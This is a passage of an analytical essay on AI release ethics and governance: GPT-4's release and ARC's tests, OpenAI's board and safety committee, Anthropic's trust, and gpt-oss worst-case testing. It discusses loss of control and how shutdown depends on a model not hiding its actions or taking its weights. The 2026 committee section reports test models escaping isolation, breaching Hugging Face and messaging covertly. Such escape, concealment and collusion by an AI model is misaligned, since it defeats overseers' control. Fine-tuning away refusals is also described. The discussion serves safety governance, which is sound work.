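Counting deaths also leaves out who bears the risk and who gains from it. A right not to be put in danger by others would forbid too much. Anyone who drives through a town slightly raises each resident's chance of dying, so if everyone could veto such risks, traffic and large engineering projects would have to stop. The defenders are right that all innovation imposes risk, and any principle that condemns the release of GPT-4 must still allow ordinary activities such as driving.

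Hansson proposes that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, but that other considerations override it when the risk is part of a fair system of exchange that benefits the person exposed. Drivers, for example, endanger one another to a similar degree, and each benefits from being allowed to drive.

The release of GPT-4 fits this model poorly. OpenAI and its customers gained directly, while a farmer who never went online shared equally in any danger of extinction and could not impose a comparable risk in return. OpenAI's defenders might say that this exchange of risks covers innovation in general, since the same farmer benefits from vaccines and better seeds that other people developed at some risk to the world. That is a good answer for ordinary harms, which later benefits can outweigh or money can partly compensate for, but it fails for extinction, which would leave nobody to compensate.

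Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, observes that individuals tend to choose the risks of their own habits, such as a fatty diet, whereas society imposes risks such as those of a gas plant. GPT-4 had risks of both kinds. Its users could decide whether to trust its medical advice, but nobody could opt out of the effects of other people using it. Häggström notes Hansson's view that an arrangement without a right to opt out should not be called "informed consent".

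Häggström's substitute is consent through democratic elections, but he does not address whether one country's voters can consent for everyone else. OpenAI is an American company, and American voters are about 4% or less of the people who would die in an extinction. A vote in the United States would have been better than a decision by one company, but most of the world would still have had no say. If democratic consent requires more than a national vote, no country could give it alone, and the requirement comes close to the universal veto that Häggström rejects.

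### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

When the odds are unknown, critics often appeal to the precautionary principle. Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023), in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, take it to require proof that a technology is safe before companies deploy it. The principle in European law and international treaties is milder. Hansson explains that it says people may, and often should, act against a danger that scientists reasonably suspect but have not proved. For example, an airline that suspects a serious engine defect should delay the flight, even if the engine later turns out to be sound, but it does not have to ground every plane that nobody has proved safe.

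The philosopher Stephen Gardiner worked out a more exact version in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). In his version, people should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only if they lack reliable probabilities and care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees. The other options must also have realistic outcomes that they could hardly accept.

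GPT-4 met the first and third of these conditions. It may also have met the second, since waiting a few months for a better chatbot is a small sacrifice. It is doubtful that it met the fourth, because after ARC's tests it was hard to describe how GPT-4 could have killed everyone without assuming abilities it had failed to show. Precaution supported a short delay to finish the tests much more strongly than it supported keeping GPT-4 from the public indefinitely.

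### What waiting would have cost

Delaying a release can also lead to deaths. Suppose GPT-4 helped doctors and researchers save 20,000 people a year. Even if a six-month delay removed the risk entirely, it would lead to 10,000 deaths, more than the 8,000 expected deaths it would prevent in Häggström's example. These numbers are invented, but anyone who objects to a release by counting expected deaths also has to count the deaths from delay. Arthur Compton, a leading physicist on the atomic bomb project, refused to make such trades at all. In a conversation that Inside Science quotes, he said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. The Trinity test went ahead anyway, so the project's leaders evidently treated some level of risk as too small to count.

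OpenAI was worried about what it called acceleration, in which competition leads developers to lower their safety standards and dangerous systems arrive sooner. It recruited forecasters with good records in prediction contests, who predicted that delaying GPT-4's release by another six months would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter launch. Their prediction was about acceleration, not about whether GPT-4 itself was dangerous. OpenAI described its use of such forecasts as experimental, and said that concern about acceleration was one reason it had already spent six months on safety work.

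OpenAI, however, argued for iterative deployment, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* has some evidence for it. Records of how people had used ChatGPT and other earlier models helped OpenAI train GPT-4 to invent fewer facts. In one internal test, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than its predecessor at avoiding such errors. Most of the examples used to train it to refuse properly also came from real users' requests, and it complied with forbidden requests 82% less often than its predecessor.

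Other industries learn this way too. Hansson describes how engineers tested car airbags in simulated crashes, with dummies representing people of many sizes, including infants and pregnant women. When airbags came into wide use around 1990, they still injured a considerable number of people, though most of the injuries were minor, and engineers needed records of real accidents to make them safer. Better laboratory tests might have found some of the problems, but probably not all.

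Society can survive and correct failures such as invented facts and airbag injuries. It might not be able to do so if a model escaped human control, because the first failure could leave no chance to correct it. Iterative deployment is therefore a good defence of GPT-4's release for most of the harms OpenAI listed, but a poor one for the loss of control that worries Häggström.

Defenders of the release can reply that a weak model lets developers learn what could go wrong before they release a dangerous one. Within weeks, hobbyists were trying to turn GPT-4 into an agent that pursued goals by itself. *AI 6 Agents of Change*, a commentary from that spring, welcomed their efforts. It argued that if such agents were easy to build, it was better for everything that could go wrong to do so soon, "while the damage would be relatively contained". This defence seems right for GPT-4, provided that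 developers do stop when these early releases go badly. The hobbyists also showed a limit of testing before release, because new tools kept adding to what GPT-4 could do. Barnes noted that by June, plug-ins had largely replaced the human who had acted as a browser in ARC's tests.

### The call for a pause

On 22 March 2023, eight days after the release, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter. Its signatories, who included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit. They wanted governments to impose the pause if the laboratories refused. They did not ask OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4.

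Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, thought the letter asked for too little and called in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. Others objected that a six-month pause was too short to solve anything, or that only the careful companies would comply.

No leading laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, and Musk started a rival AI company that year. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement on the danger of extinction from AI. Häggström takes their public warnings as proof that they knew what they were risking. They therefore cannot plead ignorance, although they were warning about future systems, not GPT-4.

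In December, OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, which tied test results to release decisions. The framework rated each model as low, medium, high or critical in hacking, help with weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and acting autonomously, and the worst rating became the model's overall risk. OpenAI had no published rule of this kind when ARC tested GPT-4. But the company had written the new rules itself and could change them, and by then there was a public dispute about who inside OpenAI had the power to stop a release.

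### If nothing happens

GPT-4 did not end the world, just as the first nuclear test did not ignite the atmosphere. If acts are judged only by their actual results, this settles whether the release was right. Hansson describes a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing under a heavy load. If the owner doesn't reinforce it and it happens to hold, judging by results alone makes this the right decision, though most people would call it reckless. This theory is also useless to anyone who has to decide before the results are known.

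Still, results affect how people assign blame. In *Moral Luck*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked and kills a child who runs into the road. A second driver is just as careless, but no child runs in front of him. People blame the first driver far more, although the two differ only in luck. Some philosophers conclude that both deserve equal blame, and that people confuse blame with what the first driver owes the child's parents. Others hold that we are answerable for what our actions cause, even when luck plays a part. On either view, the second driver should have had his brakes checked too.

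The Trinity explosion could never have ignited the air. Hansson gives the example of someone who doesn't know whether grass snakes are poisonous. They are uncertain but face no risk of poisoning, because grass snakes have no poison. In this sense, Trinity exposed nobody to a risk of a burning atmosphere, and perhaps GPT-4 exposed nobody to a risk of extinction. The complaint against the people in charge then has to be about how they decided. Someone who points a gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger without checking whether it is loaded does wrong, even if it is empty.

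A good outcome is some evidence that the people who expected it judged well. That evidence is weak when the risk is extinction, because nobody would be left to observe a bad outcome.

By this standard, OpenAI did not recklessly endanger humanity in March 2023. It had looked for the danger, brought in outsiders, published their doubts, and kept control of a model that had done poorly in the tests. But it did not wait for two checks that it had itself described as necessary for a reliable judgement, even though they would probably have taken far less time than the six months already spent. This was a relatively minor lapse, but the same omission would be much worse with a more capable model.

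### What carries over to stronger models

The best defence of OpenAI was that GPT-4 had performed badly on ARC's tests, but that defence will stop applying as models improve. ARC's team understood this at the time. It published its own account of the tests three days after the release, according to METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023). In *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations we did with GPT-4*, Barnes wrote that existing systems were not capable enough to pose very large risks, but that this could change quickly. If a model succeeds at such tests, its developer needs another reason to think it safe, such as proof that people can keep control of it.

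OpenAI's ability to switch GPT-4 off depended on the model being unable to hide what it was doing or obtain its own weights. A more capable model might be able to do either, so this safeguard may not carry over to later releases.

The objections about consent and fair exchange apply to any model, however capable. They were weak in the case of GPT-4 only because the danger was so small. The greater the danger, the more it matters that the people exposed to it had no say and that others get most of the gains.

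With stronger models, the gamble can begin before release. Barnes wanted laboratories to pass a safety evaluation before they built a much larger model, because using it internally could be almost as risky as releasing it to everyone.

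## OpenAI's board, 2022 to 2023: who inside a company decides

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, after its board had dismissed Altman and taken him back. The framework left release decisions to management and let the board reverse them. But directors can reverse only the decisions they hear about, and several former directors say they often didn't hear about them.

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and the non-profit controlled the business that built and sold the models. The non-profit's directors owed their loyalty to its mission of making AI benefit humanity, not to investors. In late 2022, three of the directors also ran the company: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. When former directors complain that nobody told "the board" something, they mean the outside members, who had other jobs and depended on these three to tell them what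 the company was doing.

Much of the evidence comes from two outside directors: Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Toner gave her account in a podcast in May 2024. Both later testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, which went to trial in spring 2026. Musk co-founded OpenAI and owns a competing AI company, and his lawyers offered the recordings of their testimony to the jury.

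### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said in the podcast (Fortune, 2024). Accounts of her testimony differ slightly, though in each the news reached her by chance. According to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, which quotes Business Insider, she first heard of the release because an employee had asked another director whether the board knew about it. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that Toner saw screenshots on Twitter.

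Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the entire board had objected to the lack of communication. Zilis has four children with Musk, but she considered Altman a friend.

Altman has said that he strongly disagrees with Toner's recollection. He described ChatGPT as a low-key research preview of technology that customers had already been using for months, and said the board had heard a lot about the plans for GPT-4. His account explains why he might have thought the launch too minor to mention, since its popularity surprised OpenAI's staff. It doesn't contradict Toner's claim that nobody told her.

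The launch mattered most for its effect on competitors, which a safety test of the model would not have predicted. Engineers testing for harmful outputs have no reason to consider whether a product might speed up a race between companies. That question is for directors who answer to a mission, but OpenAI's outside directors never had the chance to ask it.

### GPT-4 and the joint safety panel

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had set up a Deployment Safety Board to review potentially risky models before release. This panel was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. Toner testified that the panel's procedures became "less slapdash" over time, but that she still worried about its "fragility".

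Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India before the panel had approved it. *The Optimist* (2025), a book about Altman by the journalist Keach Hagey, says that an employee told an outside director about the release in the corridor after a six-hour board meeting. Altman had not mentioned it at the meeting. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the release among the warning signs that led to Altman's dismissal. Microsoft was responsible for skipping the review, but OpenAI's managers could have told their directors about it.

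Hagey also describes a case in which a director got accurate information by asking for it. Altman had told the directors that the panel had approved three contentious new features for GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that it had approved only one.

It is less clear what the directors knew about the public launch of GPT-4 in March 2023. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7* quotes Toner as saying that the board "did not know about it beforehand", where "it" refers to a product called "ChatGPT-4". Other reports of her testimony give the same account about ChatGPT, so the quotation is weak evidence that GPT-4 surprised anyone on the board.

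Another dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4 from November 2023. Toner testified that OpenAI released it without the panel's review and that Altman had told the board it didn't need one. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, was asked about a similar episode and testified that Altman had not told her the truth when he said the legal department had exempted a GPT model from review. According to Tokenfeed, a small news site, she checked with the company's top lawyer and sent the model to the panel anyway. If both women meant GPT-4 Turbo, they agree that Altman said the review was unnecessary, but their accounts conflict on whether it took place.

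David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk's side on how non-profit boards should behave. He told the jury that if Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and misled people about it, the board could not accept this, even if the model turned out to be safe. Piedmont Exedra noted that Schizer charged Musk's lawyers $1,500 an hour and was assuming facts they still had to prove. But his reasoning is sound regardless of who paid him, because a careless release is still wrong if the model happens to be safe.

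### A director compares OpenAI with Anthropic

In October 2023, Toner, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper about how governments and companies can make their stated intentions believable. It relies on the idea of a costly signal, a step that someone who did not mean it would lose too much by taking. Giving up months of sales is more convincing than promising to be careful, because a reckless company could make the same promise but would be unlikely to give up the sales.

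Anthropic had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research, saying it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It released Claude in March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT came out. Toner and her co-authors treated this delay as a costly signal of restraint. They credited OpenAI with publishing a frank account of GPT-4's risks, but thought the earlier launch of ChatGPT had overshadowed it by pushing rivals to hurry. They also repeated complaints about how easily users could jailbreak OpenAI's products.

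The comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic is fair about what each company was willing to give up. It is less persuasive about what Anthropic's delay achieved, since the race began anyway when OpenAI launched. Anthropic explained the delay only in 2023, so the delay could not have reassured rivals in 2022. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a company launched late out of restraint or for an ordinary reason, such as an unfinished product.

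Altman told Toner that the paper concerned him because the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI. His concern was reasonable, because companies normally expect directors to raise criticisms in private. But Toner's duty was to the non-profit's mission, and an honest comparison of how companies release their models could serve that mission even if it embarrassed the business.

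### Why the board dismissed Altman

On 17 November 2023, Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and a fourth director, Adam D'Angelo, removed Altman as chief executive. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records that the independent directors asked him for evidence about Altman's conduct, and that he then assembled it.

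Employees threatened to resign, and Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone else who left. The board reinstated Altman the following Tuesday, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats.

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal and published a summary of the findings in March 2024. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* reprints a later reply to Toner from Bret Taylor, the new chair, who said the investigation had concluded that the dismissal "was not based on concerns regarding product safety or security", the pace of development or the company's finances. According to the published summary, a loss of trust led to the dismissal, and Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Toner and McCauley have complained that OpenAI never gave the full report to employees, the press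 or the public.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Toner says the reasons for the dismissal were Altman's dishonesty, his resistance to oversight and complaints from two senior managers. She does not claim that a dangerous new model prompted it. Murati, who also criticised Altman, testified that her problem with him was "not about safety" but about the chaos he created. However, Toner says that Altman misrepresented the company's safety procedures. The directors may therefore have concluded that they could not rely on what he told them about safety, even if no particular model worried them. Taylor's statement does not rule this out, and without the full report, outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale dealt with it.

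Altman told the jury that there had been a breakdown in trust and a big difference of opinion. The jury sided with OpenAI, and KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims were about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the case did not resolve the disagreements over what Altman told the board.

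### What a board can answer for

Directors who meet a few times a year cannot test a model themselves, but they can ask questions, as Toner did about the three features. They can also decide what executives must tell them and arrange to hear it from more than one person. They can set the standard a model must meet before release, stop a release, or replace a chief executive who refuses to stop one.

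The power to stop releases achieves little if directors hear of them on Twitter, and good information is of limited use if nobody has decided in advance what would be too dangerous. William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's safety research teams for three years, recalls that the first version of the company's Preparedness Framework, drafted in 2023, left open whether OpenAI would release a model it had rated a "Critical" risk. When staff objected, he says, a senior executive asked whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release one. OpenAI then committed not to release such models unless it could reduce the risk. But Saunders remained uneasy that the chief executive would be the main judge of whether it had, and could overrule the internal safety advisers.

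The events of November 2023 also showed that a board's legal power may not work in practice. The directors could legally dismiss Altman, but they could not keep the company together without him. Murati supported his return because she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Firing the chief executive is a drastic response to a skipped safety review. If directors could instead hold back one model until its review was complete, their response would be proportionate and employees would have less reason to revolt.

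### Is an uninformed board excused?

On one view, the outside directors bear no responsibility for releases that management hid from them. They could not have stopped releases they didn't know about, and directors of any company have to rely on its managers. American law generally protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders to keep the board informed, so on this view the leaders are at fault if they did not.

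But ignorance is no excuse for someone who ought to have known. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith describes a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. He is unaware of the danger because he has not read the medical journal that explained it. He means no harm, and the treatment is reasonable given what he believes. If he is to blame, it is because he failed to read the journal earlier.

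Delaware's courts have applied a similar idea to company boards. In 2015, contaminated Blue Bell ice cream killed three people. A shareholder sued the directors, and in 2019 the state's supreme court let the case proceed because, on the facts alleged, the directors had made no effort to set up a system for learning about food safety problems. Directors who honestly try to set up such a system usually escape liability even if the system fails, but they do have to try, especially where a failure could kill people.

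The outside directors have a good excuse in the case of ChatGPT. They had no particular reason to expect a surprise launch, and a joint panel existed to review risky models. Even if Altman had told them about the launch, they might well have approved what looked like a modest preview, so their ignorance may have made no difference.

The excuse gets weaker over the following year. Toner testified that she "was used to the board not being informed about things". This counts against Altman, but it also means she knew the board's information was unreliable well before GPT-4 Turbo. After ChatGPT and the test in India, the directors could have demanded written notice of every major release and asked the joint panel to report to them directly. If they didn't, they share some responsibility for what they later missed. They eventually gathered evidence from senior staff and acted on it, as a duty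 to find out requires, but by then they had few options short of dismissal.

None of this excuses the executives. A board's carelessness does not make it any less wrong for a manager to deceive it, and both can be fully to blame for their own part.

### OpenAI's safety committee

In September 2024 OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee independent of management. The Decoder reported that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with their concerns. Company leaders were to brief its members on the safety tests for major releases. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, led the committee, and the other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

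The committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, on conditions. The committee belongs to the non-profit and can require the business to reduce risks, including by halting a release. On safety and security, the directors of the business must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Kolter sits only on the non-profit's board, but SecurityWeek notes that he can attend all meetings of the for-profit board. He told the Associated Press that the committee's concerns range from weapons to chatbots that damage people's mental health (Fortune, 2025).

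The committee has at least used its power to delay releases. Kolter testified in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee's requests for more information had held up releases many other times, and that nobody at the company had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, found this encouraging but pointed out that the public does not know which models he meant or why the committee intervened. The lack of resistance may mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything that would seriously hurt the company.

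Kolter described delays but no permanent refusal. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed development of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. It later cancelled a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) presented the August delay as the company's own decision under its Preparedness Framework. Management can therefore hold back a model without the committee forcing it to, which makes the committee's influence hard to measure.

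It's also uncertain how much the committee hears. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Employees had noticed as early as May that the models were exchanging messages on an improvised message board, but did not understand what this meant. OpenAI has put the committee in charge of overseeing the investigation, but has not disclosed whether anyone told it about the earlier warning signs, so directors may again have learned of a problem too late. The episode also happened before any release, and the committee's power to halt releases offers little protection at that stage unless it oversees internal testing too.

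Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff, and its members serve part-time. Everyone on the non-profit's board except Kolter also sat on the board of the business. The agreement with the attorneys general gives OpenAI a year from the restructuring to name a second director who serves only the non-profit (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). By early September 2026, OpenAI had not named one, but it had appointed two new directors to both boards. Each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. Customers may want the next model quickly, which could bias these directors against delaying it.

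The standard was also out of date. OpenAI had promised to update its framework before any model reached a critical level of capability, because the April 2025 version did not specify safeguards for such a model. When Astra came close to that level, OpenAI had to improvise its precautions. It announced in August that it would revise the framework. The board could have required that revision a year earlier without knowing anything about Astra.

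### Anthropic's trust and its shareholders

Anthropic gives outsiders a say in choosing its directors. Under the design it described in 2023, a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. In 2025, they appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

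The trustees therefore influence releases indirectly. They can choose directors who would be willing to stop a dangerous model, but the design doesn't let them veto a launch themselves. They are publicly known to have appointed directors, but not to have stopped a release. The 2023 design also lets a large enough majority of other shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This protects the company if the arrangement turns out badly, but investors could also use it to remove the safeguard if enough of them found it too expensive.

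Anthropic's shares were trading on Nasdaq by late November 2026. Like OpenAI's business, Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated public purpose. They may lawfully delay a profitable model, but the law does not specify how much weight they must give safety. OpenAI's directors are under a stricter rule on paper, because they must not consider shareholders' financial interests on safety matters.

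The listing makes it easier for shareholders to challenge how Anthropic's directors strike this balance. In an unlisted public benefit corporation, shareholders can sue over it only if they together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed one, shares worth $2 million are enough. If a company were worth $500 billion, the threshold would fall from $10 billion to $2 million. An investor could sue over recklessness or too much caution. People who own no shares cannot bring such a suit, though some users' families have sued OpenAI and Altman on other grounds. Courts also rarely overrule directors who have made an informed decision in good faith and have no personal interest in it.

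The share price probably puts more pressure on directors than the courts do. Delaying a release can lower the price immediately, but the accounts never show the disaster that the delay may have prevented. OpenAI may soon face the same pressure, because it reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the safety committee will keep its contractual rights after the sale.

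*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reports that employees of both companies feared executives would put profits before safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed out that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. That is some evidence that Anthropic's managers will accept setbacks for safety, but it doesn't show whether the directors or the trust would overrule managers who refused to.

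## gpt-oss, 2025: releasing weights that cannot be recalled

OpenAI's former directors complained about launches of hosted models, which the company could still have withdrawn. On 5 August 2025 it gave up that power over two new models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, by publishing their weights under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them. They were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger has 117 billion parameters but can run on a single data-centre chip, and the smaller can run on a laptop.

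### Why OpenAI published the weights

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that impressed the industry by reasoning well for its cost. Someone on Reddit soon asked Altman whether OpenAI would publish weights too. He answered that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history". He added, in the full reply copied on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that the matter was not its highest priority.

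In August, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) cited the usual benefits to researchers and to organisations with sensitive data, access for people in poorer countries who cannot afford hosted models, and the advantage of having the world build on American models. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, called the release a strategic response to Chinese competition. She also reported an analyst's view that OpenAI had used only publicly known design features so that rivals would learn no secrets from the weights. Commercial motives don't make a release wrong, but they are a reason for someone outside OpenAI to check its estimate of the risk.

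OpenAI first planned to publish the weights in June, but delayed because of an unexpected research result. On 11 July, Altman postponed the launch again to allow more safety tests. Gizmodo quotes his explanation that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI released the weights 25 days later.

### Testing the worst case

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often their models refused dangerous requests. Refusal rates are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do, because fine-tuning can remove the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) therefore used the company's best training methods to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could before its release. They assumed an attacker who was technically skilled and could spend a million dollars or more on computing,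 but could not build such a model from scratch.

OpenAI's researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell almost to zero, and its general abilities stayed intact. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles from security competitions.

The team compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High" risk under its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model is rated High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. If the altered gpt-oss was no better than o3, it was presumably below that level too. The team also used three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, as a baseline for what an attacker could already download.

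The biology version answered written questions well, but it beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by one point. In another test, the models had to find mistakes in laboratory procedures that scientists had written from their own work and never put online. Every model did worse than a strong human expert, who scored 36.4%. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the altered gpt-oss was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1.

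Training on hacking puzzles hardly helped. The original model had never refused these tasks, and it failed mainly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches. OpenAI also asked the models to break into five simulated computer networks, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded on any of them without help.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered versions did not reach High in either area. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), three outside reviewers (METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang) made 22 recommendations about the method. The company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent. It rejected a recommendation to give the models stronger supporting software in every test, because it expected little improvement. That omission matters more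 for published weights than for a hosted model, because people will keep writing better software for years and can use it with copies that OpenAI cannot withdraw.

As a precaution, OpenAI had cut some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data by about half. The model still did about as well on biology questions as o4-mini, a comparable model trained without that cut.

### Marginal risk when the baseline moves

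OpenAI also asked how much the release would add to what open models could already do. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase biological capabilities but would not significantly advance the frontier.

The timing of other releases helped OpenAI reach this answer. SecureBio had compared gpt-oss only with DeepSeek R1, and the altered version of gpt-oss generally did better. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the work, and OpenAI found them competitive with the altered version. Their release lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss within weeks, although the model itself had not changed.

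That is a legitimate use of the concept, since an attacker who can already download Kimi K2 gains little from a similar model. But small increases in risk can add up if each developer takes the previous release as its baseline. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged this and wrote that developers should therefore also consider absolute risk.

Their comparison may overstate or understate how much gpt-oss could help attackers. They did not fine-tune the Chinese models for misuse, so they probably underestimated what attackers already had. But they compared only test scores, and acknowledged that models can also differ in how easy they are to run and alter. OpenAI advertised that gpt-oss ran on a single chip, which is convenient for attackers as well as for legitimate users such as hospitals.

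OpenAI also passed some of the safety work on to those who build on gpt-oss, noting in the model card that they will make their own decisions about safeguards. This division is fair when a business builds a product on the model. But as with GPT-2, OpenAI still has a duty to prepare for people who download the model to misuse it.

### Open models and cyberattacks in 2026

Open-weight models have since improved quickly. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the best of them trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months in its earlier tests. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. Open models can also be far cheaper. AISI estimated from advertised prices that one long attack on a simulated network cost roughly $85 with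 Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

In late July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Aspen Digital reports that British and American government testers found it better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but significantly worse than the newest closed models.

The best public evidence of harm comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which on 24 November 2026 reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers used software originally meant for testing an organisation's own defences, which lets an AI model find and exploit weaknesses by itself. One such program, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October. The NCSC attributed the low cost of these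 attacks largely to such software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to hosted models, so keeping weights private would not have prevented all the attacks.

The agency saw no new kinds of weakness and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. Martin's account does not mention gpt-oss or say how many attackers used open-weight models. The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that open models are helping attackers do familiar things faster and more cheaply. The tests of gpt-oss checked whether the model could do something that other models could not, so they were not designed to measure the harm from the 2026 attacks, which depend on price and scale.

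### The value of waiting

OpenAI had reasonable evidence that gpt-oss was not very dangerous, but no proof. That might be enough for a hosted model, but the economics of irreversible decisions gives a reason to demand more before publishing weights. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A government that leaves a valley wild this year can still dam it next year, but it can't restore the valley after flooding it. If it may learn more about the valley's worth in the meantime, leaving it wild has an extra value, which economists call option value. Arrow and Fisher showed that this value exists even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

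Suppose a model brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods. There is a 5% chance that it is harmful, and the developer will know whether it is by the end of the first period. If the developer publishes the weights of a harmful model, the loss is 30. If the developer offers hosted access instead, it withdraws a harmful model after the first period, when the loss has reached 2.

| Choice | Value if harmless (95%) | Value if harmful (5%) | Expected value |
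|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 2 | 2 − 30 = −28 | 0.5 |
| Wait one period, then publish only if harmless | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Offer hosted access now | 2 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1.85 |

Publishing now has a positive expected value, so it passes a simple cost-benefit test, but waiting is worth 0.45 more. With these odds, publishing has a positive expected value as long as the possible loss is below 40. Because publishing is irreversible, it must also beat waiting, which it does only if the loss is below 21.

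Hosted access is worth the most because the developer gets the early benefit and can still withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in 2026 on government orders. That advantage would disappear if a hosted model did the full damage of 30 before anyone could switch it off. Offering it now would then be worth only 0.45, less than waiting.

For waiting to be worthwhile, the developer also has to learn something from it. If it knew no more after one period than before, releasing then would be worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so it would never release the model. Waiting would then be worth nothing, and releasing at once would be better. A critic who asks a developer to wait should therefore say what it could learn in the meantime. The July delay meets this standard, since OpenAI wanted time for particular tests. It is harder to say what the company would have learned from another year. It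 had already offered the public a stronger model, o3, in hosted form, although hosted use reveals little about what people will do with weights they can alter.

### If someone else will release it anyway

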